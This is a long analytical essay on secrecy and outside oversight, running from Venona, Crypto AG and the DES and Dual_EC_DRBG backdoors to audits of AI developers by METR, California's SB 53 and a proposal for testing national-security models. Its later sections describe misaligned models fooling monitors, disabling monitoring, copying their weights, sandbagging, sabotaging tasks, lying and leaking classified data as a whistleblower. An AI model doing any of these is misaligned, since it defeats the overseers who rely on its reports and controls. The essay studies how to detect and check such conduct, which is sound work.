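Moscow had already received a vaguer warning in 1944, when Lauchlin Currie, a White House aide, apparently told Soviet contacts that the Americans were close to breaking a Soviet code. Weisband joined the Russian section in 1945 and, according to the CIA history, could have reported the breakthrough by 1947. *Secrecy* (1997), the report of Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan's Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy, dates his warning to summer 1948. Either way, the Soviet Union knew within about two years of Gardner's success. From autumn 1949 it also had translations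 from Kim Philby, another Soviet agent, who received them as the British intelligence liaison in Washington.

American agencies were slower to tell one another. British liaison officers at Arlington Hall heard about the success before the FBI did. According to the chronology in NSA's *Venona Story*, the Army first approached the FBI in September 1947, and the CIA was officially briefed in 1953. The Army had a reasonable motive for keeping the CIA out. The telegrams indicated that Soviet agents had penetrated the CIA's wartime predecessor, the Office of Strategic Services, and some of those agents' colleagues might have moved to the new agency.

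### Whether anyone told Truman

The commission wrote of the decryptions, "It would appear, however, that President Truman was not told." A year later, in his book *Secrecy: The American Experience*, Moynihan wrote without qualification that Truman never learned of them.

His main evidence was an FBI memo of October 18, 1949. Admiral Earl Stone, who ran the codebreaking agency, wanted to tell Truman and the CIA's director about the decoded messages. General Carter Clarke, his subordinate, objected vehemently and appealed to Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Bradley sided with Clarke and said that he would take responsibility for informing the president if the contents required it. He also wanted the FBI to keep the contents from the CIA's director, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Origins of McCarthyism*. The memo proves that officers discussed withholding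 the secret, but Bradley may have told Truman later.

Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists found documents that weaken Moynihan's conclusion. In October 1950 the FBI learned from Venona that Harry Dexter White, a former senior Treasury official, had been a Soviet source. Hoover wrote on a memo that it would be "swell" to send the substance to Admiral Sidney Souers, Truman's intelligence adviser, and the FBI sent Souers a paraphrase on October 17. In the CIA's *Did Truman Know about Venona?* (2000), Warner, by then the agency's deputy historian, accepts that some Venona material reached the White House, but he found nothing in Truman's library to show that it reached the president. Warner thinks Souers probably didn't bother Truman with another report on White, because around that time Chinese troops were entering the Korean War and gunmen attacked the house where Truman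 was staying.

Paraphrasing the report to protect its source may matter more than whether it reached Truman. Hoover had been sending the White House allegations about White since 1945, and Truman had dismissed the public charges as a "red herring". A disguised report would have looked like one more accusation from an ex-Communist. Truman could have been told the fact without learning that codebreakers had confirmed it, which was the reason to believe it.

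The secrecy hurt American politics by keeping the best evidence out of a bitter argument over whether Soviet spies had infiltrated the government. Senator Joseph McCarthy accused people recklessly, while others defended people who really had spied. The government never prosecuted Hall, probably because it would have had to reveal Venona in court. Weisband went to prison for a year for ignoring a grand jury summons, but not for spying.

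Officials had some reason to stay silent, even after they learned of Weisband's treachery in 1950. They didn't know how much he had told Moscow. Moscow didn't know which telegrams the Americans could read, and a public trial would have revealed which of its agents were in danger. But the Americans already had the telegrams, so Moscow couldn't protect them by changing its ciphers. It had changed its ciphers for new messages on October 29, 1948, which Western codebreakers called Black Friday, according to Coldspur's *Inkblots and Bullet Holes*. Clarke had suspected a traitor for two years before an informant identified Weisband in April 1950, according to Top Secret Umbra's *The Greatest Intelligence Disaster in U.S. History*. By then, much of the damage that secrecy was supposed to prevent had already happened. The American public didn't see the first translations until 1995.

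### Crypto AG

Crypto AG sold cipher machines that governments used to hide their messages from foreign powers. American intelligence influenced its designs from the 1950s, with the agreement of its owner, Boris Hagelin. In 1970 the CIA and the West German intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company. The BND left at the end of 1993, and the CIA kept the company until 2018. *The Washington Post*, which obtained a CIA history of the operation, reported in 2020 that the firm had sold equipment to more than 120 countries, including Iran, India, Pakistan and several Latin American dictatorships.

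The company sold secure machines to a few favoured customers and weakened ones to most others. A cipher machine of this kind turns a secret key into a stream of apparently random symbols, which it combines with the message. The NSA helped design machines whose streams looked random but contained patterns that its codebreakers could exploit. If a machine had 2^100 possible keys, a computer testing a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. If a hidden flaw meant that only 2^40 of those keys produced different results, the same computer would need about 18 minutes. The customer would notice nothing, because an embassy with the right key could still read its messages.

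Swiss officials had a chance to expose this in 1977, when Crypto AG's former head of research told the federal police that German and American intelligence owned the firm and had ordered weaknesses in machines for export. The police asked the army's signals office to examine a machine, but the office couldn't get a suitable one until 1982, when a neighbouring country provided it. The office found that the circuits didn't match the user manual, but could neither prove nor disprove tampering. These details come from *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), the report of the GPDel, the parliamentary delegation that oversees Swiss intelligence.

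The next chance came after Iran jailed Hans Bühler, a Crypto salesman, for nine months on suspicion of spying. He returned in January 1993, the company dismissed him, and he took his suspicions to the press. The police questioned Bühler again in 1994, along with 20 other people connected with the firm. Only two of the people they interviewed could describe alleged tampering; the rest had heard rumours. The police closed the inquiry without establishing who owned the company.

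Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had already learned the truth about Crypto AG in autumn 1993, but it told neither its minister nor the parliamentary delegation while the police were investigating. It gathered technical details so that it could read the weakened messages too, and later did this with American consent. Only the head of the service and at most two other employees knew, according to Electrospaces' *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020). Several foreign services knew about the weakened designs before the Swiss did. Denmark, Sweden, West Germany, the Netherlands and France had cooperated on codebreaking since 1976 and exchanged details of Crypto's algorithms.

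| Date | What Swiss authorities knew |
|---|---|
| 1977 | Federal police hear the allegation from the former head of research |
| Autumn 1993 | The foreign intelligence service learns who owns the firm and that it exports weak machines |
| 2007 and 2009 | The parliamentary delegation asks about cryptology, and officials don't mention the firm |
| 2010 | The first director of a merged intelligence service hears that weak Crypto machines exist |
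| 2017 | The director learns how the service decrypts them, and declines a written note |
| August 2019 | A new director tells the defence minister |
| November 2019 | The defence ministry tells the cabinet and the parliamentary delegation |
| February 2020 | Journalists publish the story |

The GPDel found that the service had acted lawfully in working with the Americans, but that it was wrong for successive defence ministers not to know. The cooperation made Switzerland partly responsible for the firm's activities and could have affected the country's neutrality, a risk no elected politician had weighed. Swissinfo quotes the lawyer Oliver Diggelmann, who sees a clear violation of neutrality law, and the political scientist Laurent Goetschel, who thinks the question arises only if the authorities knew. One member of the delegation told Swissinfo that the service's knowledge had helped in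 a hostage case in Libya.

The delegation eventually proved an effective overseer. It interviewed 32 people, obtained operational files from a converted army bunker and gave the cabinet a secret report of about 90 pages. But it opened the formal inquiry only on February 13, 2020, after the press reports. The case closely fits Sagar's view that legislatures investigate well once somebody has leaked. The current intelligence director had been in office for more than a year before he learned that the bunker archive existed, so even the people in charge of the secrecy had begun to miss information because of it. According to the delegation, his service had also broken the rules by destroying some foreign partners' documents between 2011 and 2014.

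### Customers who kept buying

Crypto AG also provides good evidence that secrecy can work against foreign governments, because some customers kept buying its machines despite warnings. After the Falklands War of 1982, Argentina suspected that its machines were compromised. According to the CIA history, a company representative blamed an outdated voice scrambler and assured the Argentines that their main machines were unbreakable, and Argentina kept buying. Several countries suspended contracts after Bühler's story came out, but Iran, which had arrested him, soon resumed its purchases.

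Customers who suspected that a machine was rigged needed skilled mathematicians to prove it, and proof was hard to get, as the Swiss army's inconclusive test shows. Replacing every machine would have been expensive, and buyers couldn't be sure that another supplier was any more honest. They accepted reassuring explanations, much as German officers did when they concluded that Enigma was secure.

But the Soviet Union and China, the United States' strongest rivals, never bought Crypto's machines, because they suspected its Western connections. The firm kept its secret best from governments with less expertise and fewer spies. Similarly, Germany never confirmed that Britain was reading Enigma, but John Cairncross, who worked at Bletchley Park, passed Ultra decrypts to the Soviet Union.

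### Why some secrets held

Whether a secret holds depends on who is trying to learn it. A government can hide a programme from one foreign power but fail to hide it from another.

| Secret, and who wanted it | People involved | Insiders' reasons to tell | What outsiders could examine | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra, Germany | Thousands | Almost none | Losses with other plausible causes | Held |
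| Atomic bomb, Germany and Japan | About 125,000, most unaware of the purpose | Almost none | Large plants far from the enemy | Held until its use |
| Atomic bomb, Soviet Union | The same | Communist belief | The same plants, and stolen documents | Leaked during the war |
| Venona, Soviet Union | A small section and its liaison officers | Loyalty to Moscow | Very little | Leaked by 1948 |
| Crypto AG, its customers | A small circle | Conscience or a grievance | The machines themselves | Suspicions, but sales continued |

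The number of people who know a secret matters less than one might expect. Venona's small staff included a spy, while thousands of people worked at Bletchley without passing anything to Germany. Suppose one person in a thousand would betray a programme to a particular rival, a little above the share of Manhattan Project workers known to have spied for Moscow. A team of 50 would then have about a 5% chance of including at least one such person, and a team of 3,000 would have a 95% chance. But even the larger team may be safe if the rival has no sympathisers there and can't bribe anyone.

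AI companies fall between these cases. Even if few people need the details of any one breakthrough, as Aschenbrenner guessed, many more use a company's internal models or maintain its computers. Cloud providers, investors and government customers know other parts of the secret. Some insiders have already talked, as Mills's sources did.

Insiders' motives probably make AI harder to protect than Ultra was. Wartime nuclear spies acted mainly out of belief, since they risked prison or execution. An AI researcher can often profit from what they know by joining a competitor, without contacting a foreign agent. Someone who steals files may still go to prison, but usually faces a lighter penalty than a wartime spy did. Some researchers also believe that software should be open, and others fear that their employer is acting recklessly. Both groups are more likely to approach a reporter, a regulator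 or the public than a foreign intelligence service, so today's companies leak in ways that help overseers. A classified programme would deter these people with the threat of prison, but would do less to stop someone a foreign state had paid or coerced.

Stricter vetting could reduce the danger, but it could also drive experts to rivals. The United States deported the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen in the 1950s after unproven allegations of disloyalty, and he went on to lead China's missile programme. An AI project that rejected researchers because of where they were born could lose expertise in the same way.

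A big data centre is at least as hard to hide as a wartime uranium plant, and suppliers know who is buying chips and electricity, but this evidence doesn't show what a model can do. The makers of the hydrogen bomb had to test it, and *Secrecy* points out that the tests made it impossible to hide the weapon's existence. A company can test a new model inside its own building. Once it sells the model, customers can look for odd behaviour, as Crypto's customers could with their machines, though they may not find the cause. Outsiders can't do this if the company only uses the model internally.

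A leak would also do more damage in AI than in nuclear weapons. Soviet spies took about 10,000 pages, but Soviet workers still had to build reactors and make plutonium. Stolen weights are a finished product, which strengthens the case for guarding them closely.

The risk of a leak is a weaker argument for excluding overseers when a programme is already large. At an illustrative rate of one traitor in a thousand, adding eight legislators to a programme of 3,000 raises the chance of at least one traitor by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Adding them to a team of 50 raises it from 4.9% to 5.6%, so the objection is more serious there. Legislators may also be more talkative than engineers, and Currie's apparent warning to Moscow came from inside the White House. But a frontier model needs a large organisation, and a government that trusts thousands of staff and contractors with parts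 of the secret will find it hard to argue that eight cleared legislators are the main danger.

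## Whether outsiders can check classified work

An overseer with access to classified work may still see only part of the evidence. Sometimes the test results are available but the reasons for a design are not, or an auditor learns the reasons but can't publish them. The NSA, for example, helped develop two American encryption standards and kept some of its design reasons secret. Outside experts suspected it of building a weakness into each. They were partly wrong about the first standard and right about the second.

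### The Data Encryption Standard

In May 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, the civilian agency now called NIST, invited proposals for a cipher to protect unclassified government data. It planned to publish the whole design, so that security would depend only on the key, as Kerckhoffs had recommended. NIST's *Data Encryption Standard* records that the bureau asked the NSA to help evaluate the candidates. IBM submitted the best candidate, which became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977.

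DES scrambles 64 bits of a message at a time, in 16 rounds. Each round mixes in part of the key, then uses eight fixed tables, called S-boxes, to replace small groups of bits with others. Academics worried that the key was only 56 bits long, shorter than IBM had first intended, and that IBM hadn't fully explained how it chose the tables, although it had published them.

Removing one bit from a key halves the number of possible keys. A 56-bit key has about 7.2 × 10^16 possible values, and a 64-bit key has 256 times as many. At a workshop in August 1976, bureau officials said their existing machinery would need 17,000 years to try every DES key. One scientist answered that by 1990 somebody could build a $72 million machine that would try them all in a day, using many chips in parallel.

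A second workshop dealt with the mathematics. (The Senate's later account dates it to 1977, but the official report by Branstad, Gait and Katzke gives September 21–22, 1976.) The participants judged the cipher sound but complained that they couldn't fully assess it without IBM's design criteria. IBM replied that the NSA's testing had turned up sensitive information and that the agency had asked the company to keep quiet. Critics feared that the tables hid a trapdoor, a secret shortcut for whoever had designed it.

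Staff of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence interviewed people at the NSA, the National Bureau of Standards, IBM and elsewhere, read more than 200 pages of documents, and wrote a classified study. The public got a four-page summary, *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978). It cleared the NSA of tampering with the design. It also reported that the agency had convinced IBM that a shorter key was sufficient, and had "indirectly assisted" with the cipher's substitution tables. Most of the scientists the staff consulted thought DES would be secure enough for at least five to ten years, though the committee said it was in no position to settle the argument about how long it would take to search for a key.

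When the NSA later had to answer whether it had weakened DES, it cited the Senate committee's findings, according to a document in the archive of the PRIVACY Forum, an online discussion list. But the public could not check those findings, because the evidence about the tables was still secret.

IBM had held back differential cryptanalysis, an attack that compares pairs of similar messages. For example, the inputs 0110 and 0011 differ in the second and fourth positions. If the cipher mixes in the key 1100 by flipping the first two bits of each, they become 1010 and 1111, which still differ in the same positions. The attacker therefore knows the difference that enters a table without knowing the key, much as the Venona analysts could cancel out a reused pad. If the table usually turns that difference into one particular output difference, the attacker can follow it into the next round.

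The pattern that Eli Biham and Adi Shamir used to attack DES survives two rounds about once in 234 tries. It has to survive six such pairs of rounds, which happens about once in 234^6 tries, so the attacker would need the victim to encrypt more than 100 trillion chosen messages. If careless designers had chosen tables that let the pattern survive two rounds once in 16 tries, about 17 million messages would have been enough.

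Biham and Shamir published the technique around 1990. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, revealed that the team had known about it in 1974 and had chosen the tables to resist it. The tables that critics suspected were unusually strong. IBM and the NSA had kept the criteria secret because anyone who read them could have worked out the technique and used it against other ciphers. Dickie George, who had served on one of the NSA's evaluation teams, said in 2011 that the aim was to make the cipher as strong as possible because American banks and the government would rely on it (Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011)).

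The critics had a better case about the key's length. An internal NSA history, since declassified, records that the agency helped strengthen the tables but also tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48. They compromised on 56. Presumably the NSA wanted a cipher that could be broken only by trying every key, with a key short enough that the agency could eventually do so. The Senate summary accurately reported that the NSA had convinced IBM a shorter key was sufficient, but it didn't mention that the agency had wanted an even shorter one.

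In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. A 64-bit key would have taken the same machine about 20 months. DES was 21 years old in 1998, and George said his colleagues had never expected it to last so long.

### Dual_EC_DRBG

Computers make encryption keys from unpredictable numbers, and anyone who can predict the numbers can predict the keys. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four approved ways to generate these numbers. The NSA had promoted one of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, which was much slower than the others.

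The method uses an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding them together. Adding s copies of a point P together gives another point, sP. This is easy to calculate, but nobody knows a practical way to work out s from P and sP if the numbers are large. The standard specified two points, P and Q. The generator's current state is a secret number, s. To produce output, the generator calculates sQ and releases most of the bits of that point's horizontal coordinate. It then calculates sP and uses that point's horizontal coordinate as its next state.

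The danger is in how P and Q are related. Some number e satisfies P = eQ. Finding e from the two points is impractical, but whoever chose the points could have picked e first and calculated one point from the other. That person could multiply the output point by e:

e(sQ) = s(eQ) = sP.

This gives the generator's next state, and with it every later output. The generator drops 16 bits from each output, so the attacker has to try about 2^16, or 65,536, possible values for the missing bits and check each against the next output. An ordinary computer can do this quickly.

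The same trick works with powers of small numbers, as in Williamson's key exchange. Let Q be 3 and e be 5, and keep only remainders after dividing by 17. Then P is 5, the remainder of 3^5. If the state is 7, the output is 11 (from 3^7) and the next state is 10 (from 5^7). An attacker who sees the 11 and knows e can calculate 11^5, which also leaves 10, and so can predict that the generator's next output will be 8 (from 3^10).

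NIST had some warning. In 2004 one of its cryptographers, John Kelsey, asked where Q had come from, according to emails NIST later released. A contractor working on the standard replied that Q was essentially the public key for some random private key. The contractor added that the NSA had blocked another way of generating Q and forbidden public discussion of it.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft raised the problem publicly in a short conference talk in August 2007. They made a pair of points for which they knew e, and predicted the generator's output after seeing about 32 bytes of it. They said they were not accusing NIST of planting a back door and did not know whether anyone had e for the official points. Users could generate their own points, but products needing federal certification had to use the official ones.

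Many cryptographers avoided the generator after that, but the security company RSA kept it as the default in a widely used software library. In September 2013 *The New York Times* reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that internal NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. NIST soon advised people to stop using the generator. That December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made the generator the library's default. RSA denied that it had knowingly weakened its products. NIST removed the generator from its recommendations in April 2014.

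Nobody outside the NSA has produced e, and the agency has never admitted to having it. Michael Wertheimer, then its director of research, said only that its failure to drop the generator after 2007 was "regrettable". In 2012 intruders also took advantage of the weakness. They got into the source code of Juniper Networks, a network equipment maker that used Dual_EC_DRBG with its own Q, and replaced that point with one of theirs, which enabled them to decrypt Juniper customers' traffic.

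### What the critics could and could not tell

In both cases outsiders had the complete published algorithm, but the NSA wouldn't explain one feature of it. They couldn't infer the motive from the agency's silence.

| Feature | What outsiders could establish | What they could not | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DES key length | Roughly what a full search would cost | What length the NSA had asked for | A public search in 1998, and the NSA's declassified history |
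| DES tables | That they were not random | Whether the pattern made the cipher stronger or weaker | Biham and Shamir's attack, and Coppersmith's account in 1994 |
| Dual_EC_DRBG points | That whoever chose them could hold a trapdoor | Whether anybody did | Leaked documents in 2013 |

Researchers at Stanford noticed regularities in the DES tables as early as 1976 and found them suspicious. The regularities were real, but interpreting them required a technique that only IBM and the NSA knew at the time. With more effort, the critics might have found the technique themselves, as Biham and Shamir eventually did. But Shumow and Ferguson could not have learned who held e through more mathematical work, because that was a fact about people.

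The NSA could easily have removed the doubt about Dual_EC_DRBG. If it had derived Q from a public phrase by a published procedure, anybody could have repeated the calculation and seen that the point didn't come from a secret e. Designers of other standards had already done something similar. The NSA couldn't do this with DES, because a full explanation of the tables would have revealed the attack. The best available check was a review by people with clearances, and the Senate's staff reached the right answer about the tables.

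The same staff might well have missed the problem with Dual_EC_DRBG. To find it, they would have had to know that the origin of Q mattered and get a truthful answer from someone at the NSA. So an investigator with a clearance needs a mathematician's help, and outsiders, rather than the investigator, should check any claim they can verify by calculation.

### What Anthropic's private risk report changed

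Outsiders have less to examine in an AI model than they had in either standard. They cannot read its design, and if the model is undisclosed, they cannot read its answers either. For example, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report assessed risk as of July 15, when the company was using its most capable model only internally. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. It published a redacted version of the report and gave METR a fuller one.

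METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought that Anthropic was probably right about the risk, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities and much less because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

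Suppose a company's monitors catch 12 of 20 dangerous actions, and its public report describes five of them, all caught. The public would see a perfect record, while an auditor with the full list would see a success rate of 60%. (These numbers are invented, and nothing suggests that Anthropic picked its examples this way.) METR could warn readers that the hidden examples were less favorable, but readers still couldn't judge by how much.

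The review was light and based only on the internal report. Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or veto it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made small changes after the company commented, but kept all their conclusions.

### A verdict without most of its evidence

METR's next project had much better access. Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees was based inside Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use its models for free, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

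METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores since October 2025 had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. To explain the gap, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the speed-up.

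Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report quotes Anthropic's reason, that the missing details "could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to give its main conclusions and to say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some of the redacted evidence was hard to describe without revealing it. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently. By contrast, METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from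 exceptions it notes.

In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the commentator Markus Brinsa describes a case where the redacted version of the August risk report gave a different impression from the private one. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that the company might plausibly be above 2 overall. Brinsa notes that METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97. The public sentence was defensible, but most readers would not have guessed that the number was so close to 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July but thought the models had plausibly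 crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

On November 27 Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the complete assessment. The company's head for the UK and Ireland refused a week later, saying the material was commercially sensitive. White (2026) accepted in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still weighing.

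Byrne (2026) replied the same day in a letter with the same title. He granted that Anthropic might have a case against publishing the report, but argued that this was no reason to keep it from a committee that would read it in confidence. He gave the company until December 11. His argument is good. A committee that promises confidentiality wouldn't pass the material to Anthropic's competitors on purpose, so the company would have to argue that members might leak it. Members of Parliament on the Intelligence and Security Committee can already read far more dangerous secrets.

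### Access, evidence and freedom to publish

METR's dealings with Anthropic show that an auditor needs access to more than the company's own reports. David Rein, a member of METR's staff, once spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and discovered several new weaknesses that nobody could have found by reading about the systems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a METR team would get access like an employee's, and that the firm Accenture and the biosecurity group SecureBio were also working as evaluators.

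The auditor must also see the same evidence the company relied on, and readers need to know which version of a document the auditor checked. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of an earlier report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, dated February 11, and a revised version it received on March 3. It expected Anthropic to make the public text match the revision, and promised a new review if any differences affected its opinion. Without such a promise, a company could get approval for one document and publish another.

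Finally, the auditor must be free to publish an unfavourable verdict, as METR has done more than once. Anthropic had earlier argued that models could not yet cause a catastrophe by automating research, and METR judged that the company's report did not adequately support this conclusion (METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026)). The right to disclose that redactions exist is nearly as valuable as the right to publish, and the company loses very little by granting it. In classified work even this disclosure could be difficult, because a note that the government had removed a passage about a particular programme might confirm that the programme existed.

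Critics doubt that an evaluator chosen by a company can be a real check on it. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR's critical verdicts suggest that the ties have not silenced it. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because a company that controls an auditor's access can end it when the findings become awkward.

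Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, has a different objection, which would apply even to a perfectly independent auditor. A financial auditor checks accounts against rules that the profession has agreed on, so readers can learn a lot from a one-line opinion. AI researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and models can do well on safety tests because their training taught them to pass. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) therefore thinks it premature to talk of "auditing" claims about this risk. She wants companies to publish the evidence itself, so that researchers can argue about it and develop standards. On this view, METR's November verdict is a careful opinion that other experts can't test, and the redactions hinder research as well as the audit.

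Cotra is probably right for as long as experts disagree about how to read the evidence. But publishing all of the evidence isn't realistic, because some of it would help rivals or attackers, as with the DES design criteria. One compromise is to show the full evidence to two or three teams working separately and publish all their conclusions. If the teams disagreed, readers would learn that the evidence was ambiguous.

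### What developers could disclose about internal use

Auditors can look for the wrong things, so a standard list of questions helps. Charnock and colleagues propose one for models that developers use for sensitive internal work, such as writing training code, generating training data or testing other models. The list also covers models that are sold to the public, because a public model can do just as much damage inside the company's own systems as one used only internally.

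Several of their questions have short, factual answers. They include what share of the company's internal computing goes to these models, how long the models usually work without a person steering them (seconds, hours or days), and what proportion of changes to the training system a human expert reviews. Another is whether the company has tried to train or prompt a model to fool the company's own monitors, and whether the model succeeded. Other questions cover how many employees have access and which uses the company forbids.

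Some answers would be risky to publish. Competitors could infer from a sudden shift of computing power towards internal models that a company is automating its research, and feel pressure to do the same. Details of the monitoring could help an attacker or a misaligned model avoid it. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing summaries or delaying publication, and giving the sensitive details to regulators or to auditors bound by confidentiality agreements. They also propose that companies report test scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first.

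Many of these questions could also be asked about a classified programme. An agency could keep the targets secret and still say what proportion of a model's recommendations a person reviews, much as the Pentagon released the cost of the B-2. It would find it harder to say which tasks the model performs, because the tasks themselves may be secret.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has required some reporting since January 2026. Its duties on internal use apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. They must also send a summary of their assessments to the state's Office of Emergency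 Services every three months, unless they agree another schedule. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

This gives outsiders only a limited check. State officials receive the company's summary of its own assessment but have no right to test the model. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law. A company must publish a fuller report only when it releases a model, so it can avoid publishing one about a model it hasn't disclosed. Charnock and colleagues observe that neither the law nor the European Union's code of practice specifies which facts about internal use a company must disclose, though the code asks for a description of how a model has been used.

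SB 53 has a sensible rule on redactions. A company may remove trade secrets or national security information from the documents it publishes, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. It must also keep the original for five years, so an investigator can go back to it. But the law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so the law reveals almost nothing about what agencies do with the same models on secret networks.

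### Testing models built for national security

Agencies mostly have to do their own testing of models for those networks. Pistillo and Stix (2025) set out how the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies could do it in *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*, a memorandum from Apollo Research. Pentagon principles already require AI to be reliable, meaning it dependably does its job and nothing undesirable, and governable, meaning people can switch it off if it misbehaves. Pistillo and Stix argue that a model that schemes meets neither requirement.

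They want agencies to test whether a model will disable its monitoring, copy its own weights elsewhere, deliberately underperform, sabotage a task, cheat to meet its goals, gain access it should not have, or lie. They also want tests for secret whistleblowing. If a developer has trained its model to protect privacy and avoid serious harm, and an intelligence agency asks for something that seems to conflict with that training, the model might send classified data to a newspaper or to the developer's staff who lack clearances. Agencies should separately test whether their safeguards would stop a model that was trying to misbehave.

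Testing would start in a controlled setting, then move to realistic but low-stakes work with unclassified information, and only gradually to serious missions. If a model did something worrying in the field, it would go back to the laboratory. Pistillo and Stix also want agencies to write down in advance what results they expect. The tests would be part of agencies' development contracts, and a company would have to pass them before winning the larger production contract.

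Setting expectations in advance would also help outsiders check the work. Suppose an agency decides that a model may try to disable its monitoring in no more than one in 1,000 trials, and then sees no attempts in 300 trials. That is too few trials to show that the model meets the limit, because even a model that tried it in one of every 100 trials on average would have about a 5% chance of making no attempts in 300. To rule out a rate of one in 1,000 with the same confidence, the agency would need about 3,000 trials without an attempt. An inspector with a clearance would need only the limit, the number of trials and the number of attempts to catch this mistake, and the agency could often publish those numbers without describing the mission.

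The tests can't prove that a model is safe. The memorandum compares them to a background check, which can turn up warning signs but can't guarantee good behaviour, and a model that detects a test may behave better during it. An agency that wants to use a model would also have a conflict of interest, because it would set the pass mark. The pass mark may be secret too, like the classified benchmark in Executive Order 14409.

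### The school in Minab

Outsiders can't tell what part AI played in a strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, the gravest such case so far. The strike came during the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026. Palantir's Maven system, which uses AI to help find and select targets, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the war's first 24 hours. Press reports citing American officials blamed the school strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, according to *Newsweek*'s *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings on the strike by November 26.

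Those explanations would call for different remedies. If an old database still listed the building as a military site, analysts working without AI might have made the same mistake, and the records would need updating. If software ranked the building highly and an officer approved it without looking, the problem would be the review. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but each could have been checked for longer than that, because many teams would have been working at once and may have chosen some of the targets months earlier.

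The companies haven't been able to settle it either. Palantir maintains that there is no evidence its software was at fault, *Outlook India* reported in September. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to *The Next Web*. An investigator would need the date of the imagery, the system's output for that building, the warnings that people raised, and the record of who approved the strike and how long they took. The Pentagon presumably has most of this. It could publish the age of the intelligence and whether the software had recommended the target, while keeping the rest of its targeting methods secret.

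## The unpublished US rules for reviewing frontier models

Anthropic's redacted figures and the Pentagon's records of the Minab strike are evidence about particular AI systems. In 2026 the US government also withheld its rules for reviewing new models before release. Someone who accepts secret tests and results can still object to this, because outsiders can't tell whether officials are following the rules without seeing them.

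### What Executive Order 14409 set up

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on June 2, 2026. It gave several agencies 60 days to produce a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework.

The benchmark measures how well a model can attack computer systems, and a model that scores above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency. Officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

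Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together, and the partners get the model before the public so they can fix weaknesses in their own systems. Axios reported in May that an earlier draft asked for at least 90 days.

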